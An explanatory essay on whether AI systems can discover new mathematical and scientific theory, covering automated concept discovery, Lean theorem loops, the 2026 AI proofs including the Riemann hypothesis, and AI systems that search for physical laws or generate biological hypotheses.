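Evolution clearly improved the measure, but storing pieces for reuse did not reliably help. Storing them gave the best average when starting from basic arithmetic, though those results varied widely between runs, but not from the other two starting points. Tsoukalas and colleagues think the stored pieces made it harder for the language model to keep producing different programs.

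Starting from zero, equality and the operation of adding one, the system found addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. From basic arithmetic it went on to powers and primes. It was less successful at making conjectures. In the 27-element number system, it defined the operation of adding three copies of an element together, but did not conjecture that the result is always zero. By the time it found the primes, it had so many other concepts that it seldom did anything useful with the primes.

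These results are far from new mathematics. In arithmetic, the best average was about 13 per cent of the concepts on a list drawn from an introductory textbook, and AM had reached primes nearly fifty years earlier. Evolving the measure of interest is an advance on writing it by hand, but the evolution rewarded programs for rediscovering what people already found interesting, so a valuable concept missing from the textbook would have earned no direct reward. People also wrote the rules for making definitions, and Tsoukalas and colleagues describe creating such rules automatically as an open problem.

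### Rediscovering a research theorem

*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) got closer to research mathematics by starting with a capable language model, OpenAI's o3. The researchers gave o3 three little-known definitions from topology, the study of shapes and spaces without regard to exact distances. They renamed the definitions P1, P2 and P3 to make it harder for the model to recall known results. The model wrote conjectures, tried up to 16 times to prove each one in Lean, and added every proved theorem to a library that it read before the next round.

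The researchers watched for one theorem in particular, which Olav Njåstad had published in 1965, about "alpha-open" sets. The interior of a set excludes its boundary, and the closure includes the whole boundary. A set is alpha-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior. Njåstad showed that the overlap of two alpha-open sets is also alpha-open. Proving this is the hardest part of showing that these sets obey the basic rules for open sets in topology.

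The loop found and proved the theorem in 5 of 20 runs. A simpler loop, which wrote each statement together with its proof, never found it, although it produced about three times as many theorems. Kasaura and colleagues explain the difference with a short calculation. Let $s$ be the chance that the model writes a given statement and $r$ its chance of proving it on one try. The simpler loop produces the theorem with probability $sr$, while a loop that keeps the statement and makes $N$ attempts does so with probability

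$$s\left(1-(1-r)^N\right)$$

If the model is equally likely to write an easy statement with $r$ = 50 per cent and a hard one with $r$ = 1 per cent, the simpler loop proves the easy one 50 times as often. With 16 attempts at each statement, the ratio falls to about 7, so hard theorems have a much better chance of being proved.

The library also helped, as the model proved the theorem again in 7 of 80 trials when given the libraries from the successful runs. Without them, it failed in all 80 trials and, when asked in plain English, always said the theorem was false. The printed proof did not cite any theorem from the library, so the model had apparently learned ways of arguing from its earlier proofs.

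This is good evidence that a loop can build skill and prove a result it could not have proved at the start. But people supplied the definitions, and Kasaura and colleagues admit that the theorem was fairly natural to conjecture. Each run produced 106 theorems on average, and nothing in the loop marked Njåstad's as the important one, which the researchers recognised because mathematicians had already done so.

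AI systems proved much harder theorems in 2026, but mostly to answer questions people had posed. Gangloff notes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) that even the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances had a fixed objective within an established framework.

### Can a system learn what is interesting without people?

Gangloff tested how well a computer can predict which results mathematicians consider important. Contributors to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, list the main theorems and definitions in many of its files. Gangloff trained a model to predict these choices from measurable features, such as the length of the proof compared with the statement and the number of subfields the proof draws on. The table shows how often each method ranked a listed item above an unlisted one, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time.

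| Basis for the ranking | Theorems | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Features available as soon as the item is complete | 78% | 61% |
| How much later work uses it | 58% | 68% |
| A language model's opinion | 76% | 55% |

Much of what mathematicians look for in a theorem is therefore visible before anyone uses it. The ratio behind STP's elegance test scores 69 per cent by itself, so the test measures something mathematicians care about. But the features are much worse at choosing between close versions of one theorem. With clues from the surrounding text removed, Gangloff's model picked an important theorem from among several less interesting variants 33 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for guessing.

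Definitions matter more for new theories, but their value is much harder to judge from their form. The best guide to their value in the table is later use, which is some evidence for the verifier gap that Cao and Yang describe. Gangloff suggests an exploring system could keep a definition provisionally and judge it by its use.

A system could judge a definition without human help by counting how many proofs it shortens. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests valuing a new result by how much it compresses the whole network of proofs. But both measures depend on which theorems the system has chosen to prove. A definition that shortens the proofs of a million sums of awkward fractions would score well, and the system would then have an incentive to produce more such sums.

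This circularity also partly affects mathematicians, who judge definitions by problems that other mathematicians chose. But they also work on problems from outside pure mathematics, such as predicting a planet's motion or sending a message over a noisy line. A closed mathematical system gets such problems only if someone supplies them.

So far, researchers have shown that a computer can learn a useful part of what people find interesting from human choices, but not that a system can develop a comparable sense of interest on its own. Minimo came closest to working without human taste, but its conjectures grew more complex. A fair test would let a system learn its measure of interest only from its own exploration, then check whether it picks out definitions that later prove useful on problems it did not choose.

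## How much new theory the AI proofs of 2026 contain

AI systems settled several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026. People had posed all of them, so the results aren't evidence that AI can choose good questions. The proofs could still contain new theory. Galois, for example, was working on an old question about equations when he found the ideas that led to group theory. But a clever example or a new combination of known methods can also settle a conjecture without new theory.

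### Points, waves and matrices

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. The model's new contribution was this construction, which built on earlier human work. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, noted that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Gowers still thinks that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

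The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge stated in 1991, limits how strongly waves can focus on average over a period of time, rather than at a single instant. Waves that start from a ring, for example, travel inwards and briefly pile up at its centre. OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in October 2026. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. But mathematicians had worked out those implications decades earlier, so the theory of how the problems fit together already existed.

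VP ≠ VNP is Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that no method can compute the permanent of a matrix in a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the matrix's size. A matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* has the permanent *ad* + *bc* and the determinant *ad* − *bc*. For a 20 × 20 matrix, each is a sum of about 2.4 quintillion products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the best known general method for the permanent takes about 20 million, and that number roughly doubles with each added row. Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of the conjecture on 23 November 2026.

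A proof of this kind has to rule out every possible method, including methods nobody has thought of. The usual way is to find a property that all easily computed formulas share and the permanent lacks. Such a property can become a concept in its own right if it helps complexity theorists show that other calculations are hard. VP ≠ VNP therefore seems the most likely of these three results to contain reusable theory, although it is stated in Valiant's framework.

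### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that primes look random, but the hypothesis implies that their distribution stays close to an expected pattern. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million. The actual number is 78,498, so the formula is off by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million can't exceed about 550. As the range grows, the error can grow only slightly faster than the square root of its upper limit.

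On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the corresponding claim for primes in regular patterns, such as those ending in 7.

Bernhard Riemann had traced the errors to the zeta function, and in particular to the points where it equals zero. Each such zero adds a wave to the error, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. According to the hypothesis, every zero that matters has a real part of exactly ½. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki built an illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the argument into three steps:

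1. **A bound from arithmetic.** The proof considers certain weighted sums over the primes. It shows that their error never rises much above $\sqrt{x}$ anywhere between $Y$ and $Y^{3/2}$, for values of $Y$ as large as anyone likes.
2. **No zeros to the right of ½.** A zero with a real part of 0.6 would add a wave that grows like $x^{0.6}$. At one trillion, $x^{0.6}$ is about 16 million, while $\sqrt{x}$ is one million, and the gap keeps widening. For large enough $x$, the wave would break the bound.
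3. **No zeros to the left.** The zeros come in mirror-image pairs around ½, so a zero at 0.4 would need a partner at 0.6.

Steps 2 and 3 use well-understood methods. If the proof contains a new theory, it is in the bound.

### The guidance and the decisive suggestion

The bound traces back to a proof of a related hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a simple new way to prove some cases of that hypothesis. His method relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting each zero as many times as it repeats. If someone can build such a polynomial with a zero at every solution to a problem, the problem has at most 1,000 solutions. If each of those zeros repeats ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. The number of times a zero repeats is called its multiplicity, and higher multiplicities give a sharper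 bound.

The method doesn't carry over directly to whole numbers. Mathematicians usually detect a repeated zero by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they got around this. Alpöge had been trying to combine two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and guided the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. That led them to theta lifts, which mathematicians have used for decades to turn one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another. They planned to chain these lifts together so that each would imitate one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the primes up to $X$, which is about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to one million. Alpöge expected this suggestion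 to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude was far ahead by the end.

By this account, the idea was to use known methods in a new way. Stepanov's argument needed multiplicity, which whole numbers seemed to lack, but a long chain of lifts could take its place. This resembles what Farmer calls identity abduction, recognising that two separately developed structures match. The idea combines known methods, but in a much less obvious way than the word "combination" suggests.

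Quanta Magazine judges that the result, unlike other recent AI proofs, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. An earlier attempt gives this some support. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed when asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, but had proved something new about the zeta function's zeros along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Claude succeeded three months later with Alpöge's guidance.

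The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guidance, because other things had changed too. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result based on a "Stepanov determinant", and ends with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that OpenAI also announced in October that it had ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, a particular kind of possible exception to the generalised hypothesis. So one company's AI produced an idea, a mathematician at another company saw a possible use for it, and a second AI took it further. Alpöge's account is also the only first-hand one. To measure what the guidance contributed, someone would have to give the same model the same October results and let it work alone.

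### Forecasts that expected new mathematics

Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. The neuroscientist Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, reports two forecasts by the leading mathematician Terence Tao. In March 2026, Tao expected that solving such a problem would take either new mathematics or a link between previously unconnected fields. In an October podcast, five weeks before the proof, Tao said the hypothesis was out of reach for current AI and predicted that people and AI working together might get further around 2050.

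The October forecast was wrong about what current AI could do. The March forecast has held up better because it named two possibilities. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. But it may well contain a new connection. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program. The Langlands program is a large set of proved and conjectured links between number theory and the study of symmetry.

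Tao's forecast also relied on the common assumption that a problem people have failed to solve for 167 years must need a new theory. The assumption was reasonable, because people had solved many such problems by developing new theories. But people can also fail because the necessary ideas are spread over more fields than one person can master, or because the argument is too long for anyone to carry out. A proof of a famous conjecture is therefore weaker evidence of new theory than it would have seemed a year earlier.

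### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians still cannot say exactly what the new idea is, because Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that the proof's 17 million lines are more than all the Lean code people have ever written. A full version for human readers would run to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge added a short note on the ideas, but one expert told Quanta Magazine that it read "like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously.

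Volunteers took a day to settle the separate question of whether the proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes their checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the steps. None of this required anyone to understand the argument. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

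The final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of the code, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese technology report on the effort to shorten the proof. The rest builds the tools, many of which are established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean, so the proof's length is a poor guide to its originality.

Volunteers first tried to shorten the code by deleting everything the final theorem did not use, but this removed only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, then rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, a reduction of more than 99 per cent. By Jay's rough conversion, that would be fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. Since deleting unused parts had saved so little, nearly all of the reduction must have come from stating the same mathematics more concisely. Some of it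 may have come from better definitions, which would be a step towards a theory, and some from removing repetition.

Other people have been writing explanations. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a long guide written with three AI systems. McBurnett lists a shorter account by Jimmie Adriazola, which Claude drafted.

| Version | Length | What is still missing |
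|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's Lean proof, 20 November | about 17 million lines | an explanation that people can follow |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | proofs of thirteen hypotheses |
| Sernau's Lean proof, 25 November | about 76,000 lines | a full account in ordinary mathematical language |
| Adriazola's account, by 30 November | 73 pages | proofs of some steps it takes on trust |

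Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2 December 2026) reduces the argument to a short derivation but does not derive one arithmetic bound. Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses also concern this main bound. People can now follow how the bound leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but the bound itself remains hard to explain, so the new idea must be there.

Specialists in the relevant fields have started work on the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it from Thorne, a Cambridge number theorist and expert on the Langlands program.

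### How many fields the proofs draw on

Mathematicians, including Tao, have remarked that proofs found with AI draw on more areas of mathematics than human proofs do. Zador tested this by comparing five proofs that have been formalized in Lean. The two AI proofs were the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The three human proofs were of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

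Zador sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields, then assigned each file of Lean code to a field by its name and contents. From these assignments, Zador calculated two measures for each proof. The first is the effective number of fields, which is 4 if the steps are spread evenly over four fields and lower if most of them are in one. The second is the share of links between steps that cross from one field to another. The Riemann proof ranked highest on both, with an effective number of 12 fields and 29 per cent of its links crossing between fields.

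Zador, a self-described non-mathematician, warns that the sorting was automatic and was rougher for two of the proofs. Five proofs are too few to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the problem, since any proof of the Riemann hypothesis might have needed many fields. A Lean proof also has to build any tool that Lean's library lacks, and most of Alpöge's code consists of such tools, so the 12 fields may describe the established theories that the proof uses more than the new argument that connects them.

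Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. A proof is likewise a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and an AI that has read the literature of every field can search more widely. The comparison explains the breadth of the proof well, but it is less convincing about how the path was chosen. By Alpöge's account, the work started from an analogy with Stepanov's method, which would have ruled out most of the tree before the search began.

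### How the systems were trained

As far as the companies have disclosed, the systems behind these proofs are large language models trained first on human text and then by reinforcement learning. Their training text covered theta lifts, Galois representations and Stepanov's method. AlphaZero, by contrast, started with only the rules of chess. The proofs of 2026 are therefore not evidence that self-play from scratch can produce mathematics. A system that started from axioms, as Minimo did, would have had to invent automorphic forms before it could chain their lifts together.

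The proofs are evidence against Sutton's broad claim that generative AI finds nothing both novel and good, although they fit the exception for models that add something to supervised learning. Lean provided a reliable verifier, and reinforcement learning presumably made the models much better at long arguments. It is impossible to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed without testing the base models on the same problems.

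In OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes proof, as summarised by Shepherd, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time. Groups of them explored different versions of the problem, and another OpenAI system, Codex, passed insights between the groups. An intermediate result about a simpler set of equations went back into the search. The agents reached a proposed solution in 88 hours and needed another 17 to write and check it in Lean. This shows that many agents can build on one another's results during a search. It differs from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards as they interact.

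The fluid proofs also suggest how much known strategies can achieve. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster later used AI to prove a stronger Navier–Stokes result, without the outside force that OpenAI's version needed. They started with an approximate solution found by computer and then showed that an exact solution must lie nearby, an approach Tao described as one of the expected paths.

### Theorems and understanding

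The mathematicians David Bessis and Benjamin Collas hold that understanding is the product of mathematics and theorems are a by-product. On this view, a proof that nobody can follow establishes a theorem without adding to our understanding.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still useful. Yates points out that hundreds of existing theorems assume the hypothesis, and all of these now hold without the assumption. But mathematicians had already explored these consequences by assuming the hypothesis, so the gain is mostly in certainty. James Maynard, a number theorist who won the Fields Medal in 2022, told 龙 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper report *数学进入了一个新纪元*, that he had believed the hypothesis the day before the announcement and still believed it the day after. He thinks the important step is to understand why it is true, which could bring a new way of looking at primes.

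Maynard thinks AI cannot create a new system from nothing. He compared it to a runner who covers only the last short stretch of a race after people have run the rest. In the same report, the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau said that AI cannot pose the central questions. Xu Wenqiang, also a mathematician, said that it can combine existing knowledge to solve hard problems but cannot yet have a revolutionary idea like Riemann's, which was to study primes with complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers.

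Riemann's idea is a good standard for what counts as a framework, and nothing in the descriptions of the 2026 proofs clearly meets it. But the report appeared only four days after the announcement, when no one had read the whole proof. By then it was possible to judge where the proof's mathematics came from, but too early to conclude that it contains no original idea.

Others expect new ideas to emerge as people digest the proofs. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good precedent. The theorem has few uses, but number theorists have used Wiles's method to prove many other results. In a lecture McBurnett describes, Tao called for more credit for this later work, especially for the stage when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Alpöge also thinks the right concepts are still missing and, according to McBurnett, takes any real difficulty as a sign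 that "our setup is just dumb at the moment".

AI is already helping with that work, though it may be better at some parts than others. Claude contributed to Sernau's rewrite and to both explanations in the table. Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past interesting ones. Recognizing which points are interesting is also the skill that mathematical self-play systems have had the most trouble learning. People who extract a theory from Claude's proof would be doing something like what Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's chess concepts, with the advantage that every step of the proof is written down.

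Publishing habits could slow this down. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that researchers were starting to use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing an explanation. If credit goes to whoever has the first checked proof, researchers have less reason to spend a year finding out why the proof works.

Zador suggests that understanding may not be necessary. A theory small enough to run in one's head gives people a feeling of understanding, but a larger one might work just as well. This might be true for an AI system that could apply the larger theory to new problems, but a proof that only certifies one theorem does not yet provide such a theory.

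### A claim from August

In August 2026, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website stated that AI had not built any substantial new conceptual framework. Three of the four proofs came later, but they do not refute that claim, because people had already developed the concepts they use: the analysis of waves, Valiant's classes of easy and hard formulas, and the zeta function with the theory of automorphic forms.

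The claim is less secure for theories below the level of a framework. Mathematicians have long wanted to carry arguments about polynomials over to whole numbers. If long chains of theta lifts can stand in for multiplicity in many such arguments, they will be a theory in the full sense, because they will explain many cases and work on new ones. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom extended the method to versions of the hypothesis for whole families of other number systems, though its result takes three published theorems as given. This is an early sign of reuse, but these versions are close relatives of the original problem. It would be much stronger evidence if someone used the chains to solve a problem unrelated to the zeros of zeta-like functions.

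## Whether such systems can find new laws of nature

Volunteers confirmed the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, using only computers. A law of nature describes how the world behaves, so checking one requires measurements, which take time and money and may leave the answer unclear.

### How many tries a year

The table estimates roughly how much this slows a loop that learns by trial and error. The only measured rate is for A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that tries to make new materials. It ran 353 experiments in 17 days, according to 虎嗅网's *深度对话：AI for Science 爆发了，但真正的天花板还没到* (2026), a Chinese write-up of an interview with the former DeepMind scientist Yuan Cao. The other times are assumptions. The last column gives the average wait for a success if one try in 10,000 succeeds.

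| Verifier | Time per try | Tries per year | Average wait for a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker on one computer | 1 second | 31.5 million | under 3 hours |
| Simulator on one computer | 10 minutes | 53,000 | 10 weeks |
| A-Lab | 69 minutes | 7,600 | 16 months |
| Clinical trials, one after another | 3 years | one third | 30,000 years |

A company can speed up the work in the first two rows a thousandfold by renting a thousand computers, but a thousand robotic laboratories would be far harder to build and supply. At A-Lab's pace, running one experiment for each of the 44 million games in AlphaZero's chess training would take about 5,800 years.

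The results from a fast laboratory also have to be interpreted correctly. A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 36 of its 57 target materials. In 2024, chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new, because the automatic analysis had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known. A system trained on data with misidentified materials would learn to repeat the mistakes.

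Cao calls verification the bottleneck in AI for science. He thinks even a simple method would work if a laboratory could return a result every minute, because a system could keep generating hypotheses and learning from the results. Until then, developers can automate more laboratory work or make each experiment more likely to succeed.

For finding laws, choosing better experiments may matter more than running many. Twenty well-chosen experiments can pick one hypothesis out of a million, and A-Lab could run that many in a day. Kepler ran no experiments and worked from Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Slow verification is therefore much worse for a system that learns by trial and error than for one that can work out which measurement to make next. But *ULTRADISCOVERY* showed that today's agents are not reliably good at working this out. Choosing experiments well also doesn't help if the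 right hypothesis is not among those being tested.

### What a simulator can and cannot show

Simulators are attractive because they are much faster than laboratories, but they produce only the consequences of the laws their programmers gave them. BBC Science Focus considered whether a computer could discover Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*². The program would need data on objects that behave according to special relativity, for instance from a simulated world where an object's mass appears to increase with its speed, but programmers would already need to know the theory to build that world.

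This can still be enough for discovery when people know the basic laws but not what follows from them. Suppose a simulator contains only molecules that move in straight lines and bounce off one another and the walls. An agent that measured the simulated gas would find that pressure times volume, divided by temperature, stays nearly constant, even though nobody programmed that law into the simulator. Much of chemistry and materials science consists of laws that also follow from known physics but are very hard to derive. An agent could find many of them in a good simulator, although people would need to check that the simulator was accurate enough.

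Comparing a simulator's output with measurements can also help to show that a basic law is wrong. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these. The remaining 43 could have come from an undiscovered planet or from an error in Newton's theory, and the calculation could not show which.

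### Programs that look for laws

Programs have searched for laws in data since the 1970s. One of the first was Pat Langley's BACON, which looked for simple numerical laws. It used rules of thumb such as these:

- If two quantities rise together, look at their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, look at their product.
- If a quantity stays constant, report it as a law.

These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law. Let *D* be a planet's average distance from the Sun divided by the Earth's, and *P* the length of its year in Earth years.

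| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program computes *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies those two terms and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet.

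Later programs used symbolic regression, which searches many possible formulas for one that is short and accurate. In 2009 researchers at Cornell University gave such a program data from a swinging pendulum, and BBC Science Focus reports that it found Newton's second law and the conservation of momentum. Another program, AI Feynman, recovered equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures.

In all these cases the researchers knew there was a law to find, and they had usually chosen the quantities it connects. BACON, for example, received the planets' distances and periods, so it did not have to pick them out from everything else an astronomer could record, such as color or brightness.

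### From formulas to predictions

Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI has since moved away from this kind of work. In their rough history of physics, people first predicted patterns, as with the Mayan calendars that forecast eclipses without any theory of orbits. They then found formulas that fit the data, such as Kepler's laws, and finally developed theories based on principles, such as relativity, from which they could derive the formulas. The most prominent AI work has gone in the opposite direction, from BACON and its successors, which produced explicit formulas, to recent systems such as AlphaFold and GraphCast, which predict very accurately without giving any.

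They attribute this to developers' incentives. Large neural networks trained on large amounts of data often predict better than models built on human theories, so developers have good reason to stop looking for theories. But theories like relativity often emerged when data was scarce or people had misinterpreted it, and this approach is weakest under those conditions.

Shalyt and colleagues present the reversal as a trend in the most visible work, not a rule, and some recent work doesn't fit it. In February 2026 physicists and an OpenAI model published a short formula for a scattering amplitude of gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. According to Anthropic's roundup of AI for science (2026), people identified the problem and the model simplified and generalised the expressions. The physicists have since used the same approach for gravitons. So some work with AI still produces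 explicit formulas with some reuse. But this formula follows from existing theory, like the gas law in the simulator, and does not revise any basic law.

Shalyt and colleagues argue that physics would still need explicit theories that a test can prove wrong, even if AI systems made the discoveries. They take seriously the opposing view that nobody needs to understand a discovery if the system predicts well or can pass its ideas to other systems, and that translating those ideas for people might only slow the system down. In support of explicit theories, they cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who wrote in 1963 that a theory which only connects inputs with outputs lacks "conceptual handles". Developers can retrain a weather model that makes a bad forecast, but they can't point to the assumption that failed. Einstein, by contrast, could identify absolute time as the assumption to give up in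 Newton's mechanics.

They add two practical reasons. Models that contain explicit laws need less training data and do better in situations unlike those they trained on. People also find it harder to supervise and trust a system whose predictions they can't examine.

This is a good argument for making theories explicit, but less so for requiring that people understand them. AI agents could exchange a theory with definite assumptions, test it and replace the part that failed, even if no person could follow it. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that people might recognise such a discovery by how much it compresses the data. They also concede that some subjects may have no simple theory to find. Nobody knows whether protein folding has a compact law that AlphaFold has allowed people to overlook, or whether accurate prediction is the best anyone can do.

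### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In 2025, Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts well has also learned the law behind its data. They simulated many planetary systems that obey Newton's law of gravity and trained a neural network, of the type used in language models, to predict each planet's next position. The network predicted the orbits well. They then trained it a little more to output the force on each planet, and used symbolic regression to turn its force predictions into a formula.

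In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's formulas looked nothing like this. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the model had different laws of gravity for different planetary systems, all of them wrong.

The network could predict orbits without the law because an undisturbed planet repeats the same ellipse, so a model can extend the path from its shape and timing. Kepler predicted planets' positions this way without a correct account of the force. Newton's law is more useful because it also covers falling apples, tides and spacecraft. The experiment shows that accurate predictions are poor evidence that a model has found a law, but it doesn't show that neural networks can't learn one.

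In fact, Pablo Lemos and colleagues had extracted Newton's law from a neural network in 2022, in *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*. Their method had three steps:

1. They gave the network 30 years of data on the real movements of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons.
2. They designed the network so that every pair of bodies exerts equal and opposite forces on each other, and so that a body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass. The network had to learn the forces and the masses.
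3. They used symbolic regression to find a short formula for the forces it had learned.

The formula was Newton's law of gravitation, and the network also inferred the masses without being given them. The main difference from Vafa's later experiment is that Lemos and colleagues built in the concepts of force and mass, two of Newton's three laws of motion, and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. This allowed the network to find the missing law. Vafa's network had no such help, and the method it found for predicting orbits did not generalise. This is an example of Cao and Yang's vocabulary gap in a real scientific problem, and Lemos and colleagues filled the gap themselves.

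### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Multi-agent systems have made more progress in biology, where a new hypothesis is often useful even if it isn't a new law. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin as teams of agents that criticise and improve one another's proposals under human supervision.

Co-Scientist, which Google introduced in 2025, starts from a research goal written by a scientist. Some of its agents propose hypotheses and others review them. The hypotheses then compete in pairs in simulated debates, and each winner gains Elo points. Other agents combine or refine the leading ideas, and the tournament continues. Google describes the debates as a kind of self-play, but unlike AlphaZero's games, they have no rules that determine the winner. Language models judge the hypotheses, so a high rating reflects only the models' judgments.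 People later test a few of the best ideas in a laboratory to find out whether they are correct.

Some predictions by AI systems have passed experimental tests. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and several of them stopped the cancer cells from growing in the laboratory. Robin proposed that ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, might treat dry macular degeneration, a common form of blindness. Researchers ran the experiments Robin suggested, and Robin analysed the results and proposed the next ones. The experiments supported the idea in cells, though not yet in patients. These predictions are about particular drugs, so they are closer to solutions than to laws.

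One result is closer to a theory because it explains why something happens. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had found in the laboratory, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA get into many species of bacteria. The DNA makes its own protein shell and takes tails from different viruses, and the type of tail determines which bacteria it can enter. Within two days, Co-Scientist put the same explanation at the top of its list of hypotheses.

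That was impressive, but New Scientist reported that the researchers had given the system their 2023 paper, which already described how the DNA takes tails from viruses. Co-Scientist still had to infer that this could also explain the spread between species, which saved a good deal of thought, but most of the concepts were in the material it had been given. In the interview on 虎嗅网, Cao mentions a less enthusiastic user, Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Doudna reportedly said that AI had not yet proposed anything her team did not already know.

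### The Einstein test

It is hard to tell whether an AI system has discovered something or learned it from its training data. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis proposed a test for this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

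*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar proposal for scientific breakthroughs in general. In this version the system can also request experiments, and people supply the results only if the experiment was possible at the time. Without experiments, a system is limited to the evidence somebody chose to write down.

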